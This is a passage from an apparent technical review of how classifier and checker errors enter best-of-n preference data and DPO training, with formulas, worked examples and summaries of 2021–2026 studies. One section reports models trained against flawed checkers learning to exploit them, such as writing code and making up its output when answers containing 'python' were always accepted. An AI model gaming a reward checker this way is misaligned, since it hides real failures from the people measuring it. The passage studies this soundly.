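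If every pair has a definite right order, as the definition of a misordered pair assumes, then $P^*$ is always 0 or 1 and the guarantee isn't useful for any value of $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the teacher's estimate is on the correct side of one half for every pair, so the teacher would label even random pairs perfectly and selection could not improve the labels. If $\varepsilon$ is one half or more, the guarantee is zero or less. The theorem is informative only where people disagree, and there it shows that selecting extreme pairs avoids near ties.

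Large pools can help even when the condition fails. In the Gaussian model, errors have no upper limit, so some very rare pairs break any bound on $\varepsilon$ below 1, yet misordering still tends to zero as N grows. The theorem also describes only the limit of infinite N, so it doesn't imply that accuracy rises steadily with N. The evidence for that is the measured curve.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

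No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated that measurement by varying the pool size and having an independent judge check the order of the pairs, though several came close.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) varied the pool size systematically in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, but their theory assumes a ranker that makes no errors. Such a ranker always puts the best and worst of a pool in the right order, so there is no misordering to measure. In their test on UltraFeedback prompts, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 both labelled the training pairs and supplied the correct answers for the test, so its errors couldn't show up.

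Their results still help in interpreting other experiments, because they show that large pools can make the trained model worse even when the ranker makes no errors. As the pool grows, the pairs increasingly compare the very best responses with the very worst, and few compare middling ones. In a synthetic experiment, a reward model trained on 131,072 pairs was up to 10 percentage points more accurate with pools of two than with pools of eight. The rejected response was an independent random sample, so it was better than the chosen one in about a third of pairs with pools of two but only a ninth with pools of eight. Wrong labels therefore can't explain why the smaller pools did better, and best-versus-worst pairs drawn from independent pools gave the same pattern. With few training pairs, the larger pools did better. On the UltraFeedback prompts, Pukdee and colleagues found that the advantage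 of larger pools shrank as the data grew but never reversed. So if a trained model gets worse as pools grow, its labels haven't necessarily got worse.

That caution applies to the decline that Xiao and colleagues found. They used ArmoRM, an open reward model, to build best-versus-worst pairs and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on them with DPO. Corrected for answer length, the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions, was 45.2% with five samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. They didn't check whether the pairs were in the right order.

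Their other comparisons suggest that the problem comes mainly from the rejected responses. With 400 samples, they kept the top response as chosen but replaced the lowest-scored response with one about two standard deviations below the average, and the win rate rose from 42.0% to 49.1%. Normal errors can't explain this through misordering, since a narrower gap makes misordering slightly more likely. Lowering the chosen response to two standard deviations above the average made the result 2.7 points worse when the rejected response was the lowest-scored one, and 1.6 points better when it was the more moderate one. If most of the chosen responses had been overrated, this change should have helped in the same way as the first. Perhaps ArmoRM gave its lowest scores to some good responses. Or perhaps the lowest-scored responses were so obviously broken that the model learned little from avoiding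 them, in which case the labels were right. An independent judge would have to check the pairs to tell which explanation is right.

Xiao and colleagues favour overfitting as the explanation, and the best-versus-worst pairs did give the lowest training loss of the six combinations whose loss they plotted. To support this explanation, they also calculate that large gaps between the reward model's scores weaken the training signal. This is less convincing because they put those scores into the DPO loss, which does not contain them.

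The order of a pair is easy to check when the question has a known answer. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compared ArmoRM with a simple vote, which prefers the final answer that occurs most often in the pool, on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, and the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic. On all three, ArmoRM more often ranked a wrong answer above a right one, while the vote produced more ties. On ZebraLogic, which was unlike ArmoRM's training data, the vote put 12.3% more pairs in the right order. The paper used a single pool size for each task, at least for the chosen responses, so its figures don't show how misordering changes with n.

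They did measure how the quality of pairs changes with the strength of the vote. On MATH, they first kept every question whose leading answer got at least 10% of the votes, then raised the threshold in steps to 70%. The chosen responses were more accurate than the rejected ones by 18 percentage points at the lowest threshold and by 68 at the highest. This difference equals the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of misordered ones, with ties left out. So requiring a stronger vote made the labels more reliable, as the formula for normal errors would suggest. But part of the improvement must come from dropping hard questions, because the number of pairs fell from 6,700 to fewer than 700.

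A pair can be misordered even when the gap between its scores is large. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such pair from the public training data for SimPO, a variant of DPO. The reward model ArmoRM scored the wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the language model to be trained on the pair favoured the right answer by 5.5 points on its implicit reward scale.

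They then tested the effect of deliberately selecting for such conflicts. One selection rule favoured pairs with a large reward gap that the language model ranked the other way, on the theory that training on these would teach it the most. Another favoured pairs with a large gap that the language model ranked about equally. They took the top 10% of pairs under each rule and had GPT-4 judge them again. GPT-4 agreed with ArmoRM's label noticeably less often under the first rule. A large gap alone makes misordering less likely, but also selecting for disagreement can make it more likely again.

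*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an audit of public DPO datasets, used a separate reward model to check whether each chosen response scored higher than the rejected one. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated four responses to each prompt, the reward model often disagreed with GPT-4. The audit did not vary the number of responses per prompt. Its rate of disagreement is also not a rate of misordering, because either scorer could be wrong when the two disagree.

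## Where have selected errors been found in practice?

The most direct test so far used mathematics problems. Human evaluators found many unsound solutions among the answers an automatic checker had passed, and the share was highest on the problems that were hardest for the model. The checker's error rate predicts a small part of that pattern.

### Why wrong answers gather on hard prompts

Suppose a checker returns only pass or fail. It passes every right answer, but it also passes a share ε of the wrong ones, which is its false-positive rate. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability α, then right answers that pass make up α of its responses, and wrong answers that pass make up (1−α)ε. The share of passing answers that are wrong is therefore

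$$\Psi=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 5%, wrong answers make up 4.8% of the answers the checker accepts on a prompt the model gets right half the time, and 49% on one it gets right 5% of the time. The checker accepts the same fraction of wrong answers in both cases, but on the harder prompt the model gives more wrong answers and far fewer right ones.

Pool size does not appear in the formula, because passing answers are tied and a larger pool doesn't make a randomly chosen one any likelier to be wrong. But pool size does affect which prompts enter the data. A preference pair needs at least one answer that passes and one that fails, and if ρ = α + (1−α)ε is the pass rate, a pool of n contains both with probability

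$$1-\rho^n-(1-\rho)^n$$

The table applies both formulas with ε = 5%.

| Model's chance of a right answer | Passing answers that are wrong | Prompt yields a pair, n = 2 | Prompt yields a pair, n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3% | 9% | 54% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 17% | 36% | 99% |
| 5% | 49% | 18% | 81% |
| 1% | 83% | 11% | 63% |

If half the prompts have a 50% chance of a right answer and half have a 5% chance, the share of chosen answers that are wrong rises from 16% with pools of two to 24% with pools of 16. The share rises because larger pools turn more of the hard prompts into training pairs, even though nothing changes within any prompt.

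Larger pools are more likely to contain an occasional failure on a very easy prompt, so they also let in more of these prompts. This can outweigh the effect of the hard prompts. If half the prompts have a 95% chance of a right answer and half have a 20% chance, the share of chosen answers that are wrong falls from 13% to 11% as the pools grow.

When a wrong answer passes, both answers in the pair are wrong. The pair isn't misordered, but training on it still favours one wrong answer over another.

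### What human evaluators found

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, argue that larger pools add riskier prompts to the data. They prove a version of this for prompts on which the first passing answer appears only at attempt N. Before seeing any attempts, they treat every value of α as equally likely, and they then average Ψ over the values that remain plausible. The integrals in their proof simplify to

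$$\bar\Psi(N)=\frac{\varepsilon N}{1+\varepsilon N}$$

With ε = 5%, the expected share of false positives is 9% when the first pass comes at the second attempt, 29% at the eighth and 44% at the sixteenth. The proof assumes that ε is the same for every prompt, but in practice it varies, since a wrong method is more likely to reach the right answer on a multiple-choice question than on an open-ended one.

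To test the prediction, Rao and colleagues sampled up to eight solutions per problem from Qwen3-8B and ran a checker that compares only the final answer with a reference. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a fail. Three people with doctorates in mathematics then divided up 100 passing solutions from each group and rated them without knowing which group each came from. Two judge models rated another 1,000 passing solutions per group.

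| Share of passing solutions rated as false positives | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluators | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, each human figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The rise from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% is about three standard errors of the difference and probably isn't. Both judge models showed the same upward trend but flagged only a quarter to a half as many false positives as the human evaluators, so a developer who audited the data with either model would have thought it much cleaner.

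Many of these false positives may have the right final answer. The judge models were instructed to fail any solution with a serious gap in its reasoning, including lucky guesses, and the answer-matching checker can't detect such gaps. The formula above gives 28% at two attempts only if ε is about 19%. Wrong final answers to open mathematics questions seldom match the reference at such a high rate, which suggests that many of the false positives are solutions with unsound reasoning.

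In one of their examples, a Llama model is asked for a, the whole-number part of √2, and for 1/b, where b is the decimal part. One of its solutions starts sensibly, degenerates into strings of unrelated words, and then gives 2.414 as its final answer. The solution passes because 2.414 is close enough to the reference answer of √2 + 1, which is itself incomplete because it leaves out a.

The three groups also don't correspond to datasets built with pools of two, four and eight. The last two groups contain only problems on which the first two or four solutions, respectively, all failed. A problem whose early solutions all passed but whose later ones included a failure is in none of the groups, although a larger pool would add it to the data too. The 49% therefore describes the hard problems that pools of eight add, and the rate for a whole dataset built with pools of eight would be lower. The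 experiment is direct evidence of classifier error in self-generated text, but it measures how errors concentrate across prompts and doesn't compare the highest-scored solution to a problem with other solutions to the same problem.

### Did larger pools produce worse models?

Rao and colleagues also trained models on pairs from pools of different sizes, as a baseline for their own method, which corrects failed solutions. For each problem, they paired a random passing solution with a random failing one and trained with DPO. They did this for four rounds of 40,000 problems each. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with standard deviations over three random seeds.

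| Model | Before training | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.9% | 21.7 ± 0.5 | 21.1 ± 0.8 | 20.6 ± 0.5 | 20.7 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2% | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 57.5 ± 0.4 | 57.3 ± 0.4 | 57.8 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6% | 56.7 ± 0.4 | 56.5 ± 0.2 | 56.9 ± 0.0 | 56.9 ± 0.2 |

Going from two samples to 16 lowered the Llama model's score by one point, raised the smaller Qwen model's by 1.1 points and barely changed the larger Qwen model's. In a separate single-round test with DPO on Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy without extended reasoning rose steadily from 33.7% to 36.3% over the same range. With extended reasoning, it rose from 37.6% to 40.6% at eight samples, then fell to 39.9% at 16. Larger pools did not generally harm these models, even though they probably brought in more false positives.

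The Llama result is also hard to attribute to false positives. Pools of 16 produced 16,241 training pairs for that model and pools of two produced 5,246, so the amount of training changed along with the pool size. When Rao and colleagues trained every version on 5,000 pairs, accuracy was 21.3% for pools of two and four and 21.4% for pools of eight and 16. They describe a drop at 16, but the accuracies they report don't show one. If false positives had caused the one-point decline, some of it should have remained when the amount of data was equal.

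Another experiment introduced errors deliberately by replacing the reference answer with 0 for 20% of the problems. If the right answer is 7 but the reference is 0, the checker fails every right solution. This can create a worse kind of pair, in which the rejected response is right and the chosen response is wrong.

The Llama model produced a solution matching the false reference 4.3% of the time with pools of two and 28.1% of the time with pools of 16. The extra chances to match nearly account for the increase on their own, although Rao and colleagues describe the large pool as an adversarial search for the checker's mistakes. If the rates are shares of the corrupted problems, 4.3% with two samples implies that about 2.2% of single samples match, and 16 independent samples would include a match about 30% of the time.

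Yet the model trained with pools of 16 ended up much more accurate. Its accuracy was 19.5% after the first round and 19.1% after the fourth, while accuracy with pools of two fell from 20.0% to 12.7%. Rao and colleagues attribute this drop to a shortage of usable pairs. The smaller pools yielded only about 3,700 pairs, compared with 14,800 for the larger ones, but 5,246 pairs had been enough for the Llama model's best result with clean labels. Whatever the cause, choosing the pool size with fewer errors in the selected data would have produced the less accurate model.

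### Filters judged by the model they produce

Developers were using small classifiers to filter web text before they used them to rank a model's own samples. Several studies have varied how strict the filter was and tested the models trained on the remaining text.

An early example is *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021), which appeared a year before the over-optimisation curves for reward models. Gao used fastText, a simple text classifier, to distinguish raw web pages from OpenWebText2, the standard of quality. The filter favoured pages that resembled OpenWebText2 but kept a few low-scoring pages at random. The mildest setting discarded 41% of documents and the harshest 93%.

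As Gao made the filter stricter, the average performance of models with 1.3 billion parameters across 13 tasks first improved, then got worse. A shortage of data can't explain this, because Gao drew more raw text for the stricter filters to keep every training set at 40 gigabytes. The best setting differed from task to task, and some tasks showed no clear trend. With the strictest filter, the KL divergence between the filtered and unfiltered text was at most 2.7 nats, about the same as taking the best of 39 samples.

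A systematic preference for one kind of text fits a decline in quality better than random noise does. Gao suspected Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people optimise for it, and specifically the form in which the measure is the goal plus noise. But independent normal noise alone can't make quality fall, and a second experiment supports the systematic explanation. Gao trained another classifier to distinguish books from web text and applied it to the filtered data. If the filter had favoured good writing in general, the share of book-like documents should have risen. Instead, it stayed about level until the filter was discarding around 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier.

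This evidence is indirect because nobody rated the documents that the filter kept. The experiment shows a worse model and a narrower range of text, but no error rate. The text was also human-written and from the web, where a classifier can confuse quality with genre. Responses to a single prompt usually differ less in genre, so that mistake is less likely.

With enough computing power, it may be better not to filter training data at all. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of a random 670-million-token sample from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The loosest filter kept about half the text, and the strictest, which ends with a fastText quality classifier, kept 2.1%. They trained models of several sizes on each version for many passes and measured how well the models predicted text from three other collections.

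For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text was worse than four of the five filtered versions throughout. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually beat all five. Large models could benefit from added documents whose words were in random order, presumably because related words still appeared together. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would overtake one standard filtered version at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times the figure they give for the largest current training runs. They therefore expect filtering to remain useful when computing power is limited.

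Unlike in Gao's comparison, a stricter filter here leaves less text, and the model has to repeat what is left. The filtered versions can therefore do worse even if the filters chose well, because the discarded documents also contained something worth learning. Mohri and colleagues measured only the trained models, not the filters' errors, so their result is not evidence that the filters overrated the documents they kept.

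Some errors in selected responses may still harm large models. Mohri and colleagues expect irrelevant text to do little harm but false statements in ordinary contexts to do a lot, because a model trained often enough on the statement that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. They searched the archive for pages related to test questions in four subjects and had GPT-5-mini classify them. Pages supporting the right answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one. In self-generated data, an overrated wrong answer is much closer to the harmful case, because it is a false statement given in reply to a real question.

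### When the size of the error is known

An experimenter can also create classifier errors deliberately and vary their frequency. Rathi and Radford (2026) did this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using a filter that removes individual tokens. The filter was meant to keep a model from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while leaving related subjects such as biology intact. Without added errors, filtering made training about 7,000 times less efficient on medical text for their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters.

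Their best classifier has 224 million parameters and disagrees with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. The reference labels came from the internal features of a larger model and contained systematic mistakes of their own. Rathi and Radford then flipped the classifier's labels at random, so that some medical tokens stayed in the data and some harmless ones disappeared. If the classifier has accuracy $a$ and each label flips with probability $r$, the error rate becomes

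$$1-a(1-r)-r(1-a)$$

so flipping 5% of the labels raises it from 11% to about 15%. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each noise level. The first small increases in error did the most damage to the filter's effectiveness, and further increases mattered less and less.

Filtering is sensitive to labeling mistakes because a missed medical token goes into the training data, and removing a harmless token elsewhere does not offset it. Neural networks often cope well with random label mistakes when learning to classify, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. Selecting good responses tolerates more mistakes than filtering does, since a few bad responses among thousands need not defeat the purpose. But if the aim is to exclude a rare and serious fault, the filtering result is the closer comparison.

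Rathi and Radford could recover some of the lost effectiveness by lowering the threshold for removal. The filter then caught nearly all the medical text but also removed much more of the harmless text, which made the models generally worse. Large models declined less because they learned more from the remaining text.

Small classifiers often learn from another classifier's labels. To test the effect of this, researchers trained a weak classifier on a 13-million-parameter model and used its labels to train a stronger one with 224 million parameters. The stronger classifier became more accurate than the weak one when the labels applied to single tokens, but was consistently less accurate when they applied to whole documents. A score for a whole response is more like a document label, so a larger classifier won't necessarily correct the errors in the labels it learns from.

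These experiments used web text and evaluated the filters mainly by the resulting models. They show how much a known amount of added random error can matter, but not what happens when a classifier repeatedly favours the same kind of mistake.

### Filters checked against another judge

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), human raters examined that kind of mistake. The researchers, at DeepMind, tried to stop a 1.4-billion-parameter model from writing toxic text. In one method, which was close to best-of-n, they sampled up to four continuations of a prompt and returned the first that a small BERT-based classifier scored below 0.01 for toxicity, or the lowest-scoring one if none scored that low. They also filtered the model's training data and steered its internal activations as it wrote.

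They measured toxicity with Perspective API, a separate and widely used classifier that was trained on online comments and estimates the probability that a text is toxic. At least three people also rated each of 300 continuations per method, a sample that deliberately included many with high scores. Their average toxicity ratings fell along with the automatic scores, so selecting with an imperfect classifier did make the output less toxic.

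The high scores that remained were much less reliable. After the strongest interventions, human raters in Welbl and colleagues' study considered most of the continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Texts that mentioned a social identity were especially common among these false positives. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

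The loss of reliability is partly due to the same arithmetic as for hard mathematics prompts. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of texts are toxic, 9% of the flagged texts are false alarms. If only 0.5% are toxic, 69% are. As a model improves, real faults become rarer, so a developer who keeps resampling and rejecting the responses with the worst scores can expect a growing share of the rejected responses to be acceptable.

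This is direct evidence about classifier error in text that a model wrote. But it concerns texts that still scored badly after the interventions, and raters didn't compare the winner of each pool with the samples it beat. The raters also agreed only moderately (0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so some of the apparent errors reflect differences of opinion about what is toxic.

Selection can also remove a subject from the output with little effect on average loss per token, the usual measure of model quality. Welbl and colleagues prove that a filter that accepts at least a share $a$ of samples can raise this loss by at most $-\ln(a)/m$ for a text of $m$ tokens. With an acceptance rate of 1% and texts of 100 tokens, the limit is 0.046 nats per token. A filter could reject nearly every text about female actors and stay within this limit, so a small change in loss doesn't show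 that the filter affects all subjects equally.

We can calculate enrichment directly from published counts for a more recent small classifier. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) built French and English language models from web text. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality and trained XLM-R base, a much smaller model, to reproduce the labels. They then compared the two models' labels on 10,000 documents. The first column of figures below covers all 10,000, and the second covers the 2,630 that the small classifier labelled high.

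| According to the large model | All documents | Labelled high by the small classifier |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 24.9% | 73.4% |
| Medium quality | 60.5% | 23.7% |
| Low quality | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| Overrated by the small classifier | 11.6% | 26.6% |

If the large model's labels are right, selecting the documents that the small model labelled high nearly triples the share of high-quality documents compared with the original collection. It also makes documents that the small model overrated 2.3 times as common. Serious mistakes are rare, since the small model gave a high label to few of the documents that the large model labelled low.

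These figures don't include errors that the two models share. Godey and colleagues then selected the top 10% of the English documents by score, a stricter cut than any in the table. If overrating is more common among the highest-scoring documents, more than 26.6% of that selection would be overrated.

Web pages sometimes contain questions copied from the benchmarks that developers use to test models. Godey and colleagues found that common neural quality filters tend to give such material very high scores, so filtering can increase the share of test questions in the training data. A quality label wouldn't reveal this preference, because a clear, well-written exam question may deserve a high score for its prose. It is an error only because the developer wants a model whose test results reflect its ability.

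That makes it hard to judge a filter by benchmark scores. Godey and colleagues selected for good writing instead of educational value, and their models scored below comparable ones on benchmarks. But a language model that judged writing samples from the models tended to rate theirs higher. Saada and colleagues (2025), cited by Mohri and colleagues, found that filtering with a quality classifier could improve benchmark results without making a model better at predicting high-quality text.

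## What does a model learn from the selected pairs?

Errors in the selected pairs matter only if the trained model learns them, and it learns systematic errors far more readily than idiosyncratic ones, which usually cancel out over many pairs. A systematic error pushes the model in the same direction each time, so more data makes the model learn it more firmly.

### Why some errors cancel and others add up

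As an invented example, suppose 10% of a model's responses end with a needless summary, and the classifier overrates those responses. After selection, 25% of the chosen responses and 4% of the rejected ones have a summary. If the two responses in a pair are independent, only the chosen response has a summary in 24% of pairs, and only the rejected one has it in 3%. The remaining pairs give no information about summaries.

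An idiosyncratic error can also rank an undeserving response first, and that response may happen to have a semicolon in its first sentence. But when only one response in a pair has the semicolon, such errors are just as likely to favour the other one. If 10% of responses have this feature and it doesn't affect the score, only the chosen response has it in about 9% of pairs and only the rejected response has it in about another 9%, with a slight difference due to chance.

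| Number of pairs | Net pairs in favour of summaries | Typical chance imbalance for semicolons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 2,100 | 42 |
| 1,000,000 | 210,000 | 424 |

The systematic imbalance grows in proportion to the number of pairs, while the chance imbalance grows with the square root of that number. The systematic imbalance is 5 times as large as the chance imbalance with 100 pairs and about 500 times as large with a million.

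In the Gaussian model, the cancelling can be exact. Suppose the classifier adds b points of unearned score per unit of length, and the rest of its error is idiosyncratic. A learner that recognises quality and length, but not the quirks of individual wordings, fits a reward of the form $w_q q + w_f f$ to best-versus-worst pairs, where $f$ is length. With unlimited pairs, the weights satisfy

$$\frac{w_f}{w_q}=b$$

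The idiosyncratic error doesn't affect how much weight the learner gives length relative to quality, because it makes the labels less predictable without favouring longer or shorter responses. Pool size doesn't affect this either, because a larger pool widens the score gap, which increases the average differences in quality and length by the same factor. The learner therefore overvalues length exactly as much as the classifier does.

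Such a learner can be more accurate than the classifier that labelled its data. In the earlier worked case, the classifier has a reliability of 0.5 and misorders 25% of random pairs. If length explains half of the classifier's error variance, the learned reward has a reliability of 0.67 and misorders 20%. It would misorder no pairs if all the error were idiosyncratic, and 25% if all of it came from length.

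### What experiments with flipped labels show

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found that reward models tolerate a lot of label noise. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public preference datasets with 30% of the labels flipped at random. In 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the reward model kept more than 90% of its best accuracy. The lowest figure was 79%.

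These percentages understate the loss, because guessing gets half the pairs right. A model that falls from 70% accuracy to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing. Still, the models kept most of what they had learned.

Shen and colleagues found that the flipped labels made the models less confident but did not reverse their preferences. If people prefer one kind of response 90% of the time, flipping 30% of the labels lowers its share of wins to 66%. That is still a majority, which is enough for a reward model to rank the two kinds correctly.

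A systematic error can reverse the majority. Suppose exactly one response is padded in 10% of pairs, the padded response is worse in half of those, and the classifier always prefers it. Only 5% of all labels are wrong, far fewer than in the flipping experiment. But the padded response wins in all of those pairs, so the model learns that padding is better.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random and systematic errors directly. The experimenters used reinforcement learning to train language models to add and subtract decimal numbers. The model wrote several answers to each problem, a checker accepted or rejected each one, and the update made accepted answers more probable. Because the experimenters knew the right answers, they could deliberately add errors to the checker's decisions.

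Random errors mostly slowed learning, even when the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers or rejected half of the right ones. Rejecting right answers in one common format also only delayed learning, because the model learned to avoid that format. But accepting every answer that contained a particular word did lasting damage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker, stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". The model could write "Certainly" and still do the sum, but with "python" it learned to write code and make up the code's output.

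Even random errors can do harm. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that flipped the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for only 30% of questions were flipped.

### The reward implied by best-versus-worst pairs

Pukdee and colleagues worked out what reward function a model would learn from such pairs with unlimited data. They first assume that the chosen and rejected responses come from separate pools, so that the two are independent. The reward that minimises the usual preference loss is then

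$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{P_{\text{best}}(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{worst}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where $P_{\text{best}}$ and $P_{\text{worst}}$ are the probabilities that $y$ is the best-of-n and the worst-of-n. The constant $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt and doesn't affect their ranking.

With continuous scores, dividing the winners' density at score quantile $u$, $n\,u^{n-1}$, by the losers', $n(1-u)^{n-1}$, and taking the logarithm gives

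$$r(u)=(n-1)\log\frac{u}{1-u}$$

up to the constant. The average of this reward over winners is the best-versus-worst KL divergence calculated earlier. At n = 5, a response at the 90th percentile gets a reward 8.8 above the median response's, and one at the 99th percentile gets 18.4 above it. A larger pool stretches the whole curve without changing the order of the responses. The original scores affect the reward only through their ranking.

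Both responses in a real pair come from the same pool, which breaks the assumption of independence. If response A outscores response B, no pool can produce a pair in which B is chosen and A is rejected. The loss therefore keeps falling as the reward gap between A and B widens, and no finite reward minimises it. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the rewards are kept within a fixed range, the solution approaches the formula as n grows. For best-versus-worst pairs, their bound on the remaining difference shrinks exponentially with n.

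Larger pools have two opposite effects on how much data the learner needs. They reduce it by increasing the margin, the difference in learned reward between two responses, which makes a small estimation error less likely to reverse their order. The margin between responses at the 40th and 60th percentiles is 0.8 at n = 2 and 5.7 at n = 8.

But larger pools also reduce what Pukdee and colleagues call connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons cover the test comparisons. Connectivity is low if two reward functions can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs. The middle fifth of responses makes up 20% of the chosen responses at n = 2, 1.6% at n = 8 and 0.03% at n = 16. Data from large pools therefore provides little direct evidence about how to rank ordinary responses.

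In the theory, margins grow in proportion to the pool size n while connectivity can shrink exponentially, so larger pools help most when pairs are scarce. On UltraFeedback, 2,048 pairs from pools of 16 trained a reward model as accurately as 8,192 pairs from pools of two. The smaller pools needed half as many responses, 16,384 instead of 32,768. When an automatic classifier labels the pairs, generating the responses often takes most of the compute, which favours small pools.

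Although Pukdee and colleagues assume a perfect ranker, the formula uses only the ranking, so it also applies to a fixed classifier that makes mistakes. The quantile $u$ is then a response's place in the classifier's ranking, and with enough data the learned reward reproduces that ranking, including its errors. A flawed response at the 99th percentile of the classifier's scores gets the reward for the 99th percentile.

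The classifier's idiosyncratic errors cancel only because a real model is trained on a tiny fraction of possible texts and has to generalise from features they share. A learner with unlimited data that could treat every text separately would reproduce these errors too, because a fixed classifier makes the same error on a text each time.

### From the learned reward to the trained model

DPO turns this implied reward directly into a change in what the language model writes. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that if chosen and rejected responses are independent, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

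$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses.

In the example with needless summaries, suppose the chosen and rejected responses differ only in how often they include a summary. The odds of a summary are 8 times as high in the chosen responses as in the rejected ones. After DPO with β = 1, the model would therefore write a summary 47% of the time, compared with 10% before training and 25% in the chosen responses. With β = 0.5, it would do so 88% of the time. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone would aim for 25%, because it trains the model to match their distribution. DPO can therefore amplify a classifier's error beyond its frequency in the selected data, even when every step works as designed.

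For best-versus-worst pairs, the two formulas combine to multiply a response's original probability by

$$\left(\frac{u}{1-u}\right)^{(n-1)/\beta}$$

The LLM-jp-4 recipe uses four samples and β = 0.5, which gives an exponent of 6. With any exponent above 1, this factor rises so steeply near u = 1 that almost all the probability goes to the responses with the highest scores. This optimum is much more extreme than best-of-n, and it depends on the part of the ranking where a classifier's errors can do the most harm.

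Actual training stops far short of the optimum. Xiao and colleagues, for example, made a single pass over the data with a very low learning rate. The formula gives the direction in which training moves the model, and the learning rate and number of steps determine how far it moves.

### Why the lowest-scored response can be a poor example

Xiao and colleagues also found a decline in models other than the instruction-tuned Llama. They built best-versus-worst pairs from pools of 5 to 200 responses for the base Llama and for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B. Performance declined for the base Mistral and improved slightly before declining for the instruction-tuned Mistral, while it fluctuated for the base Llama.

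They then sampled 200 responses per prompt and picked seven by their ArmoRM scores: the highest, the lowest and the ones closest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. They trained each of the four models on each of the 21 possible pairings, which produced 84 models.

Pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ usually worked best. With the instruction-tuned Llama, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points above the conventional recipe with five samples. Pairing the highest with the lowest of the 200 gave 43.1%. Pairs with small gaps did badly, and μ + 2σ against μ + σ reached only 34.6%.

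The earlier comparison with 400 samples per prompt was part of a longer series that shows where the problem arises. The chosen response is always the sample with the highest classifier score.

| Rejected response | Win rate of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% |
| Near μ − 2σ | 49.1% |
| Near μ − σ | 48.3% |
| Near μ | 48.2% |
| Near μ + σ | 42.3% |
| Near μ + 2σ | 28.4% |

Rejected samples that score anywhere from the mean down to μ − 2σ work about equally well, so μ − 2σ is probably not special. The recipe that Xiao and colleagues finally recommend also suggests this. It rejects the lowest-scoring of five random samples, which they describe as a stand-in for μ − 2σ. But if scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean.

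They also tried rejected responses with scores near μ − 3σ and μ − 4σ, which did about as badly as the lowest-scoring one. This adds little evidence, because the lowest of 200 normal scores is on average about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, so the response closest to μ − 4σ is usually the lowest-scoring one.

The harm has at least three possible explanations. The classifier may give its lowest scores to some good responses, or the contrast may be too easy to teach the model much. The lowest-scored responses may also be texts that the model would almost never write. Making them even rarer would then achieve little and might disturb other probabilities.

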